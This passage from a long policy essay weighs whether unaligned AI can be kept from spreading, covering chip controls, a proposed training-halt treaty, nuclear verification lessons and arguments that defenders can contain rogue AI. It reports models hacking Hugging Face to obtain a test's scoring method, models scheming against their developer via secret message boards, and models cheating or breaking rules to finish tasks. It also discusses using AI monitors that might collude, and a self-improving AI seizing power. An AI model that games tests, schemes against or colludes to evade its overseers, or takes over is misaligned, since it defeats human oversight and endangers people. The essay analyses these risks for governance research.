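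Governments have started to make data centres check their customers, though for another purpose. A US rule of 16 November 2026, part of the country's chip controls, requires data centres to investigate who owns or controls the companies they serve. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold for a licence at the computing power of about 750 H100s, and the limit applies to companies based in China and certain other countries. That is about 21 times what it takes to hold one copy of Kimi K3, so the rule can hinder training a large model but would hardly affect someone who wanted to use one. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that some Chinese companies are already looking for access through local entities without obvious ties to China, so even large customers may be hard to identify.

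### American limits on Chinese models

Businesses are easier to regulate than individuals because they have auditors, contracts and a reputation to lose. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, lists regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings as options.

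The previous year, the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which ChinaTechNews says would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence. The list mainly restricts what Americans may send to listed organisations, so it's unclear how well it would stop anyone from downloading a file.

The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a *New York Times* report that the White House preferred banning specific models to banning all Chinese ones. By mid-October, the White House had done neither. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no Entity List action. It describes a mix of purchasing bans, support for American open models, and technical defences that companies such as Anthropic use against distillation. The November rule on data centres concerns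 Chinese companies' use of American chips, not Americans' use of Chinese models.

Targeted limits could protect a government department from a model that it has reason to distrust, but they do very little about misuse. In October, according to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. No US government purchasing rule would have stopped them. Dario Amodei made the same objection to a ban on business use. Even businesses could end up using a restricted model, because a company can buy software from a supplier that built it on a Chinese model without saying so.

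### Private machines

A government could make it a crime to possess a particular model, as many countries do with certain images. Police could then charge anyone they found with a copy, and the threat of prosecution would deter some people. But police would need a reason to search someone's computer, and running a model offline seldom gives them one.

To do better, a government would need to inspect private computers routinely or require chips that block certain models. Either would be an extraordinary intrusion to catch a few people. Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, argues that open weights are the only way an AI can truly be the user's property, and also that they remove "the possibility of gatekeeping". Both claims describe the same fact, so it's hard to see how a law could restore gatekeeping without ending the user's ownership.

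### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried before to stop software from spreading abroad. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Companies could easily get export permission only for weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations.

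Strong encryption spread despite American export rules. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies were soon abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so supporters published PGP's source code on paper and people overseas scanned it back in. Foreign companies sold strong encryption too, American companies complained about lost sales, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the controls.

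The controls did have an effect, even though this case seems to clearly support premise 4. For most of a decade, ordinary people outside the United States used the weak encryption that came with their browsers, because few of them looked for anything better. People with a strong reason to hide their messages could get PGP. The controls therefore worked on the people the government had least reason to worry about. They also left a lasting security problem, as researchers found in 2015 that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

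The analogy with encryption is poor in some important ways. The mathematics of encryption was public, so a competent programmer anywhere could write a strong program, whereas a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Controls that apply before release should therefore work better for AI than they did for encryption. The encryption program PGP also ran on any home computer, while the largest models need rented hardware, so cloud providers could help enforce limits in a way that nobody could in 1995.

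Encryption also mainly protects whoever uses it, and the government eventually accepted that online shopping needed it. Officials might keep restricting a model for much longer if it could help somebody make a biological weapon. But for a smaller model that people have already downloaded, most of these differences disappear, and encryption looks like a fairly close precedent.

### Whether bans only move use elsewhere

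A common objection to bans is that they move use into less visible channels instead of reducing it. If popular websites remove a model, people who still want it turn to file-sharing networks and obscure hosting companies. Governments then know less about who has the model, and honest users may download copies that someone has tampered with.

The objection is strongest when the ban applies to hosted models, because the provider was monitoring those users before they left. Dawn reports that the June directive increased interest in open models. One founder called it "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. But most of that period came before the directive, and closed models were also getting more expensive,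 so the drop is weak evidence that the directive pushed users to open models.

A ban on open weights would sacrifice less oversight, because people who run a model on their own machines are already out of sight, wherever they get their copies. Some of them would find it too much trouble to get new copies from obscure sources and would use a hosted model instead, where the provider can watch for abuse.

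The usual reply to the objection is that a ban doesn't have to stop everyone. It makes a model slower and more expensive to get, and most people give up when something is a nuisance. The history of encryption supports this. How much a ban helps depends on the kind of harm.

Suppose 10,000 people would misuse a model if they could download it freely, and a ban deters 95% of them. If the harm is fraud, and each person does about the same amount of it, the ban prevents 95% of the damage. Now suppose the harm is a catastrophe that a single person could cause, and each person has a one in 1,000 chance of causing it. Without the ban, a catastrophe is almost certain. With the ban, 500 people remain, and the chance is still 39%. If each person's chance is only one in 100,000, the ban is well worth having, because it reduces the chance of a catastrophe from about 10% to 0.5%.

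Counting everybody as equally dangerous overstates the ban's benefit. The people who give up are mostly unmotivated or unskilled, and the remaining 500 probably include most of those who could do serious damage. A ban can also lose its effect over time if somebody makes the model easy to find and install, as people have already done with models stripped of their refusals. Getting the model then takes hardly more effort than it did before the ban.

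## Limiting training and chips instead of access

Limits on who may use a model apply only after somebody has built it. Governments could act earlier by stopping anyone from training a dangerous model, which would leave nothing to publish, steal or retrain. This is the best objection to premise 4, because an authority that can't police millions of users might still police a limited number of large data centres.

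Most of the detailed plans come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out MIRI's view that AI development on its current course is likely to end in catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. The plans are drastic for that reason, but a government that worried only about biological weapons could use the same tools.

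### How the regime would work

The regime that Barnett describes in *The Closing Window* follows a draft treaty from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The regime has five parts:

1. Governments prohibit training runs that use more than a set amount of compute.
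2. They gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and check that nobody uses them for prohibited training.
3. They track chip production, so that new chips go only to monitored data centres.
4. They restrict research that would undermine the limits, such as work on more efficient general-purpose training.
5. Each country applies these rules at home and lets other countries verify that it does.

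The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, but it would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24, so nobody could legally train either model again. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model.

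Other proposals are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which name a limit. Those four would ban training runs that use more than a set number of operations, from 10^24 in the strictest proposal to 10^27 in the loosest. By ChinaTalk's figures, the largest Chinese training runs use about 20 times the strictest limit but about a fiftieth of the loosest.

The level of the cap matters a lot, because the regime limits how capable models can become but does nothing to align them. Below the cap, developers can still publish weights and users can still remove the models' refusals. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would still allow models like today's open-weight ones, so unaligned versions of them would remain available to anyone.

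The research limits are the most unusual part. Scher and colleagues think they are enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points to a loose precedent in American nuclear law, the "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it. But AI researchers have published their methods for years, so a similar doctrine could cover only new discoveries.

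### Why training is easier to restrict than use

Training a model on 100,000 GPUs takes a large building and a great deal of electricity, but Barnett says a few GPUs can run the finished model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says compute is convenient to regulate because governments can detect it, measure it, and deny people access to it. Detection is still imperfect, since electricity use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation.

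Running a model is much harder to detect than training one. Sixteen H100s, few enough to escape monitoring under the draft treaty, have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so they could run a top open model with a terabyte of weights. Kimi K3 is larger and would need to be compressed first. To control use as well as training, governments would have to monitor clusters that a small business could afford, and even smaller ones as models became more efficient. Barnett thinks this could be prohibitively difficult.

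### Why nobody can verify deletion

Suppose a company trains a dangerous model, then offers to delete the weights. Inspectors can confirm that a particular disk is empty, but they can't confirm that no copy exists elsewhere, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

Deletion is harder to verify because of how developers train models. They usually run many instances of a model on different hardware at once and save its weights repeatedly, so copies end up in many places. Even a tamper-proof log of the whole process might not prove that every copy is gone. Barnett notes that somebody could extract weights from secure hardware through a side channel, a physical signal such as a chip's power use, and that the developer could do this much more easily than an outsider. He calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem".

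Rival governments would therefore have to assume that copies survived, and would want to monitor how the developer used its chips for as long as the model remained dangerous. Even that monitoring could start too late, because the regime works properly only if it begins before anyone trains the first dangerous model, and Barnett admits that nobody knows how to recognise that moment in advance. For the same reason, the regime can't do anything about models people have already downloaded.

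### Chips that nobody is tracking

The regime's main advantage is that very few companies can make advanced chips. The Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites estimates from the Institute for Progress that the United States will produce the equivalent of about 6.9 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 from China's Huawei. The machines used to make these chips and the memory that goes into them also come from a handful of suppliers. Tracking new chips is therefore fairly feasible, and Barnett considers it much easier than finding those already sold.

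Smuggling shows how hard the second task could be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the 660,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

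Trade records also suggest this. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Inspection doesn't always prevent smuggling. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the indictment describes orders worth $2.5 billion, of which at least $510 million worth of servers reached China. The FBI says the defendants staged fake equipment to pass audits. These are allegations, but inspectors would need to do more than count servers to detect this kind of deception.

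A correction in Epoch AI's *Changelog* implies that the world had around 20 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, so the 660,000 smuggled chips would be about 3% of the total. But they would be enough for at least six frontier training runs, which need 10,000 to 100,000 chips each. As Scher and colleagues argue, the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so a regime that found 97% of the world's chips could still fail.

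This evidence somewhat understates how well the regime could work, because the Chinese government currently has no reason to help enforce American export controls. If China had signed the treaty, it could search its own data centres, and its police could investigate much more easily than foreigners can. The United States and China would still suspect each other of hiding some chips.

Delay makes it harder to limit training and chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the same share of chips goes missing each quarter, the missing computing power grows just as fast.

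### Other ways the regime could fail

Developers could also avoid large data centres. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that training spread over many small sites could exceed the proposed limits, but that chip registries, limits on memory, whistleblowers and inspections would restore much of the control. Ansari, who is more pessimistic, cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over practically all computing. Ansari doesn't go that far, but thinks large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training methods keep improving.

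Falling compute requirements are probably the most serious problem, since they would weaken this limit just as they weaken the thresholds in existing laws. If a dangerous capability takes 100 times the legal limit today and compute requirements fall threefold each year, it would come under the limit in about four years. If research limits slowed the fall to 1.5-fold a year, that would take about eleven years. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring home computers is possible and consider it morally undesirable. They also warn that progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut compute requirements by an estimated factor of 7.2.

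A state could also refuse inspection, most likally at military sites. One refusal can undo the arrangement, since rivals are unlikely to stop training while they suspect someone else has continued. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. Their treaty therefore provides for sanctions and, if those fail, other means of disrupting a project. Barnett says this could extend to military force in extreme cases.

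Some of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate chip shipment tracking and data centre inspections as ready now, but say that chips that report their own location or block prohibited work have no working prototypes. Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty were the least mature. He cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own computation would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

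The total is five and a half to eight years, longer than the four years it would take the capability in the example above to fall below the limit. Governments could do without such chips by switching off their data centres and letting rivals check that the power is off. This is crude but probably quite reliable, though it would end most use of existing AI, which the regime is supposed to protect.

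### What nuclear inspection achieved

Supporters of the regime often compare it with nuclear arms control, where hostile states accepted inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well that worked. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not building them. Its standard agreements cover the sites a state declares, and later agreements called Additional Protocols let inspectors look beyond those sites.

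| Inspection system | What it achieved | What it missed or left untested |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA checks on declared sites | No known attempt to divert a significant quantity of material from an inspected site | Secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
| IAEA checks with Additional Protocols | Detected undeclared activity in Iran | Iran is the only known serious test |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian missile treaties with on-site inspection | Only one accusation of serious secret cheating | Neither side is widely thought to have tried to exceed the limits by a large margin |
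| Nuclear test bans | Sensors detected all six of North Korea's known tests | A possible test in 1979, before the current sensor network |

Seven states have tried to acquire nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none succeeded. North Korea came closest. IAEA inspectors found on their first inspections that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared, but diplomacy failed to stop the weapons program, and the country left the treaty several years before it built a bomb.

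The record also suggests that states can change their minds about inspection. The Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections in the SALT I agreements of 1972 because it feared espionage, but accepted them in the INF Treaty of 1987. Both superpowers eventually told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which is at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. Baker concludes that the problems of verifying an AI treaty could become manageable if governments first develop secure ways to inspect chips and start with a limited system that they can strengthen, which is how all the strongest nuclear verification systems developed.

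*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that the analogy is limited because chips aren't radioactive, which makes them harder to detect than uranium, and because releasing a model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. The second difference seems much more important. An inspector can weigh plutonium and notice that some is missing, as happened in North Korea, but someone who steals a model's weights copies them and leaves the original unchanged.

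The consequences of a single failure differ even more between nuclear weapons and AI. When North Korea built a bomb, no other country acquired one as a result, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty went on working fairly well for everybody else. If one state trained a prohibited model and published the weights, or lost control of them, anyone with suitable hardware could run it. An AI treaty with the same record as the Non-Proliferation Treaty might therefore fail completely.

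There may be more to learn from the bargain behind the nuclear treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed to inspections partly in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which criticizes restrictions on access, discusses this exchange as a model for AI. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest offering reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure. Their treaty is fairer in one way, because its ban on large training runs also binds the leading powers, while the nuclear treaty lets five states keep their weapons.

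### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is that it would hurt the industry and financial markets, give up the American lead and forgo useful AI, perhaps for decades. They accept this, but reply that people could keep today's models and that developers could still build specialised systems, such as self-driving cars. That would preserve a lot, but not whatever medicine or science would gain from better general models. They think even a 10% chance of extinction justifies the sacrifice. A reader who puts the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably reject the treaty, and facts about chips would not settle that disagreement.

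The regime also involves a lot of surveillance. Inspectors would have ongoing access to data centres, and governments would track individual researchers. Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification fundamentally conflict, although some methods could check what chips are doing without revealing everything. Supporters reply that watching a few large sites now is less intrusive than watching everyone's computers later. This is a good argument for acting early, but it depends on the research limits working. If they don't, falling compute requirements will push the regime towards monitoring home computers anyway.

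A related worry is that whoever runs the regime would have enormous power. A government that could switch off another country's chips would have power over that country's economy, and Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable. One proposal would require a majority of a group of governments to approve certain training runs, but nobody has designed it in detail. Scher and colleagues respond that the alternative is worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. That reply will only persuade people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Barnett and Scher compared scenarios and rated a halt and light regulation as having the same medium risk of locking in a bad regime, but they rated a halt better on loss of control, misuse and war.

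Political support is the weakest point. Scher and colleagues say the will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and little has changed since. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, and the White House accord doesn't limit training compute. MIRI's researchers propose starting with smaller steps, such as tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated and sharing information between governments. Barnett stresses that these steps wouldn't halt anything and would cost relatively little. They would make a halt possible if leaders later wanted one, perhaps after a frightening accident. But leaders might change their minds only after somebody had trained the model that frightened them, when it would be too late to rely on limits on training.

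### How this changes the conclusion

Premise 4 is too strong. As long as a few factories make nearly all advanced chips, the United States and China could probably stop anyone from training a much more capable model for some years, if both wanted to. The capability would then never appear at the frontier, so it couldn't spread from there. Any weaker arrangement, such as rules about release, downloads or customers, leaves a trained model in existence, and a single failure is enough to make it public.

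The regime is also the most demanding version of equal rules, because the same ceiling applies to every developer in every country. It might make capabilities more equal too, since the leaders could not go past the ceiling while others gradually caught up. Everyone would then have AI of roughly that strength, whether or not it was aligned.

The conclusion that unaligned AI of any given capability cannot be prevented from reaching anyone should therefore be qualified. Preventing it would require a halt that begins before anyone has trained the model in question, puts nearly every large cluster under inspection, and includes every major state. Even such a halt might not work for long. How long it could last depends mostly on the research limits. At the rates in the earlier example, a hundredfold margin between the legal limit and a dangerous model would last between four and eleven years.

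## Whether equally capable defenders can contain unaligned AI

Supporters of equal capability, the other kind of level playing field, assume that some people will get unaligned AI. They expect most people to use AI for decent purposes, and they think those people's systems can contain the dangerous ones. If they are right, the argument about spread could be entirely correct without disaster following.

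### OpenAI's founding idea

In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first.

Altman and Musk announced OpenAI in December 2015. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account of a dinner at which they discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They preferred many, because competing systems could check each other, much as people work together to stop criminals.

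In an interview quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the journalist Steven Levy asked whether making AI available to anyone would also empower a Dr. Evil. Sam Altman replied that most humans are good and collectively contain the bad ones, and that he expected many AIs to do the same. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly stronger than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong.

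Altman claimed that many well-behaved AIs can stop a few bad ones and, separately, that a monopoly on AI would be dangerous. A monopoly could be dangerous even if the well-behaved AIs can't stop the bad ones.

Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, thought the plan was a terrible gamble. He imagined a Dr. Good, who discovers how to build a very powerful AI but wants to test it first, and a Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother with tests. If Dr. Good publishes what he knows, Dr. Amoral can download it and run the AI untested, so the least careful person determines how soon it is used.

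Alexander's objection depends on AI being hard to control and on a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from unimpressive to superhuman in about a month. In a hard takeoff, giving everyone their own AI wouldn't help, because people would have useful AIs under their control only very briefly. He accepted that OpenAI's approach made the most sense if progress was slow and control was easy.

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, raised a similar worry in an email that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

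*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* replies to Alexander that a fast takeoff is unlikely, because intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing, and gaining knowledge requires interacting with the world. It adds that governments could detect secret AI systems by the resources they use.

A decade later, progress has been fast but not very sudden, and open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier. Developers have had less success controlling AI. OpenAI's own models, for example, broke into Hugging Face. Governments would also struggle to detect a trained model running on a few rented chips.

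### The same models with different amounts of compute

Howard revived the idea in 2023 as an alternative to licensing. He argued that most people aren't "Bad Guys", so society would be safer if experts everywhere could use the full power of AI to study threats. He also pointed out that if an AI can find a weakness in sensitive infrastructure for an attacker, it can presumably find it for a defender too.

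That is a good argument about finding weaknesses, but defenders also have to fix them, and an attacker needs only one machine that nobody has fixed yet. Howard concedes that securing every machine of a vulnerable type could be a big job, though he considers it much smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers.

Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg gave a different reason for confidence in a 2024 letter defending open models. TIME reports that he argued that if everyone has similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more compute can check bad actors with less. By his argument, defenders win because they can run more copies of the same model, or run it for longer.

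The playing field is much less level than it sounds, because everyone gets the same model but safety depends on the right people having far more computers. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risk, told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". He expected authoritarian states to use open models to strengthen their power.

Zuckerberg developed the idea in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were wrong, whereas courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one. He expects the same of other conflicts between people with competing interests.

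The comparison helps us think about monopolies, but it is a poor guide to violence. In a lawsuit, each side can answer the other before a judge decides, and the loser can often appeal, whereas an attacker doesn't have to give the victim a chance to respond.

When Zuckerberg discusses misuse directly, he again relies on inequality. He writes that defenders will have more compute and, in some cases, more advanced models. He also proposes that frontier companies give governments partly trained versions of new models, so that officials can start fixing weaknesses before anybody else has the finished model. The proposal is sensible, but it would deliberately give defenders a head start.

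Meta's own releases don't give everyone equal capability. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta trained its new Glimmer models by distilling Muse Spark, a larger model that it keeps proprietary. Fortune (2025) reports that Zuckerberg had already left open the option to stop publishing models, saying that a significant change in AI's capabilities might make open release unsafe.

Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay came days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Platformer criticises Zuckerberg for treating safety as a matter of who has power, when people may not be able to control the systems at all. A balance of power between people doesn't help much if their AIs aren't actually aligned with them.

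### Relative power

Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI and Harvard, makes a more careful case for containment in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. He first claims that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs and is believed to have chemical and biological weapons. A country with that arsenal might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea is poor and isolated today because other countries are stronger.

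North Korea is only a partly reassuring example. Nobody has disarmed it, because its weapons deter anyone from trying. Fear of retaliation presumably restrains its leader too, but it wouldn't restrain a person or an AI willing to be destroyed, or an attacker nobody could identify.

Barak then simplifies by measuring intelligence in compute, which people can use for attack, defence or neutral purposes such as making money. He argues that the world stays fairly orderly because societies spend much more on defence, policing and other ways of keeping the peace than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on causing harm. AI will let each side do more with the same resources. If defenders keep a large enough advantage in compute, they should be able to roughly preserve today's balance.

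AI might amplify attacks more than defence, but Barak points out that the difference isn't infinite. He also thinks that the difficulty of an attack may grow faster than its size. For example, killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many smaller attacks. On this view, completely destroying humanity would be extremely hard, even for a highly intelligent attacker.

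It also isn't clear that attackers fail for lack of intelligence. Barak mentions Pearl Harbor, 9/11 and the attack of 7 October, where more intelligence would have helped the defenders. He suggests that better calculation might even have dissuaded the attackers, since such attacks usually didn't advance their goals. This seems right about attackers with political aims, but someone who wants destruction for its own sake would have no such reason to hold back.

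Barak doesn't claim that this guarantees safety, and he accepts that an unaligned superintelligence could do massive harm. He concludes only that no absolute level of intelligence makes one unaligned system fatal. The outcome depends on what the other systems do and whether people can control what they do. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* he adds that a much more intelligent player can predict an opponent's strategy and use moves the opponent doesn't know exist. He therefore thinks good actors could turn many contests in favour of defence if they have far more compute and use it wisely.

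### Copying the other side's strategy

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a related idea, the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future, a group of humans with similar resources could use a comparable strategy to gain about as much influence. Influence here means things like money and computing power, which people can acquire now and decide how to use later.

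Suppose humans with aligned AI control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The humans could divide themselves into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If the AI found a way to get rich, every group could do the same. Each of the 100 parties would then end up with about 1% of the influence, so humans would keep about 99%.

In practice the majority might do better, because it could stop the minority from doing something bad. But the assumption also has many exceptions, several of which matter a lot here. Christiano listed eleven ways it could fail and still considered it a useful approximation, while some other researchers think the exceptions invalidate almost all of it.

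The most basic requirement is that people can build aligned AI. If the only very capable systems are unaligned, the 99 groups have no capable aligned system with which to copy the strategy. Even if aligned systems exist, an alignment tax would make them less competitive. If they achieve only 80% as much with the same compute, defenders need 25% more compute to keep up.

Some strategies also work only for unaligned AI. An AI that doesn't care about people could threaten to release a plague, and humans couldn't credibly make the same kind of threat, because they need a living planet and the AI may not. The AI could demand half of everything in return for not destroying the world. It might also manipulate the people whom aligned AIs obey, which could be easier than defeating those AIs.

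The defenders also have to coordinate. A single AI can pursue one plan, whereas 99 human groups have laws, rivalries and different goals. They may not know they have an opponent until it attacks. They also want to spend most of their resources on ordinary life. If the AI devotes all its resources to gaining influence and the humans devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI's eventual share could be nearer 10% than 1%.

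### How large the unaligned share can be

A simple model shows how much these advantages matter. Let u be the share of the world's AI compute that attackers control, and suppose everyone else uses the remaining 1 − u for defence. Let k be the amount of compute defenders need to cancel one unit of attackers' compute, a measure of the offence-defence balance. Defenders can keep up as long as 1 − u is at least k × u, so the largest attacker share they can contain is 1/(1 + k).

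If attack and defence are equally easy, defenders can contain attackers who have up to half of all compute. If defence takes nine times as much effort as attack, the limit is 10%, and at 99 times it is 1%.

However, nobody will spend all their compute on defence. If everyone except the attackers spends a fraction f of their compute on it, the limit becomes f/(f + k).

| Defensive effort per unit of attack (k) | Limit if others spend everything on defence | Limit if they spend 10% | Limit if they spend 1% |
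|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 9 | 10% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.10% | 0.01% |

Society's willingness to pay for defence therefore matters about as much as the technology. Barak similarly recommends always reserving a large enough share of compute for safety research, monitoring and other protective work.

The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips in April 2026. If defenders need 9 times as much compute as attackers (k = 9), and a tenth of everyone else's compute goes to defence, defenders could contain attackers with a combined total of about 220,000 chips. Running one copy of Kimi K3 takes at least 35 chips, so this would be roughly 6,300 attackers running one copy each. If k were 99, the limit would be about 580 attackers.

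On this measure, defenders seem able to contain ordinary criminals even if attacking is much easier than defending, but they might not be able to contain a state. The chips that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, an estimated 3% of the total, would be well above the limit at k = 9 if a government used all of them for attack.

Nobody knows the value of k, and it surely differs between kinds of attack. It depends partly on whether defenders can share their work. A software fix is very easy to copy, so a single repair can protect millions of computers. But if defenders must guard 100 sites separately, and attackers can concentrate on any one of them, k could be around 100 even though attack and defence are equally easy at each site.

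The model also assumes that defenders know which systems are on their side. Millions of copies of one AI model aren't independent, so a hidden fault in a popular AI model could move a large share of the world's compute from defence to attack at once. Distributing that AI model more widely would make the problem worse.

Barak argues in his 2026 essay that current models show "bounded misalignment". They may cheat at a task or break rules to finish it, but they generally don't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If so, people can have one copy of a model watch another without much fear that the two will conspire, and can catch more faults by adding more monitors. He doesn't rule out that more capable models will start to scheme.

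The events of that summer are mixed evidence. In the Hugging Face attack, the models seemed to be trying to get a test's scoring method, so their goal was at least related to their task. But Platformer also cites revelations that OpenAI's models had used secret message boards for months to scheme against the company. Using AI models as monitors would be much less useful if they joined in such scheming.

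### Attacks that nobody can undo

The model's most serious omission is the possibility that a single attack could cause irreversible harm. Comparing total effort makes sense for fraud, where defenders can tolerate some losses and learn from them, but it makes much less sense for a catastrophe.

Suppose defenders stop 99.9% of attempts to cause such a catastrophe. If people make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. To reduce that chance to 1%, defenders would have to stop all but about one attempt in 100,000. Having 99 times as much compute as the attackers doesn't ensure this reliability.

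Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) is a general version of this worry. The hypothesis is that at some level of technological development civilisation will almost certainly be devastated, unless governments become much better at preventing individuals from doing harm and at cooperating with each other. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and an electric current. Alexander's 2015 essay begins with a similar story, in which well-meaning people who fear that one country will monopolise nuclear weapons send every household instructions for making a bomb from car parts. Within a week, people have blown up both hemispheres.

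For some weapons, k might be so large that the containable share is practically zero. In that case, it wouldn't matter that most people were good or that they had the same weapon.

Barak rejects the hypothesis. He argues that if aligned superintelligent systems dominate, they will discover any dangerous technology first, which would give people time to prepare. He also thinks Bostrom underestimated governments, which mobilised quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic and enforced harsh restrictions.

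Discovering a weapon first helps only if a defence exists and people can put it in place in time. Physicists have understood nuclear weapons for some eighty years, but the main protection is still that the materials are hard to get and governments fear retaliation. The pandemic is also an awkward example of timely defence, because the restrictions came after the virus had begun to spread. In his 2026 essay, Barak contrasts that quick response with the slow response to climate change, and he is less sure whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in biology.

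Still, nobody has shown that an individual with AI could make such a weapon, and Barak's point about the rising cost of very large attacks gives some reason to doubt it. Even if the hypothesis is true, containment could work well against most misuse, but it would fail against the technology that made the hypothesis true.

### Whether self-improving AI favours the first attacker

The 2024 post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that containment could fail even if alignment succeeds completely. In its scenario, many people have AI that reliably follows its owner's orders and can improve itself. Eventually, someone orders their AI to hide, become more intelligent, build weapons, and take over before anybody can respond.

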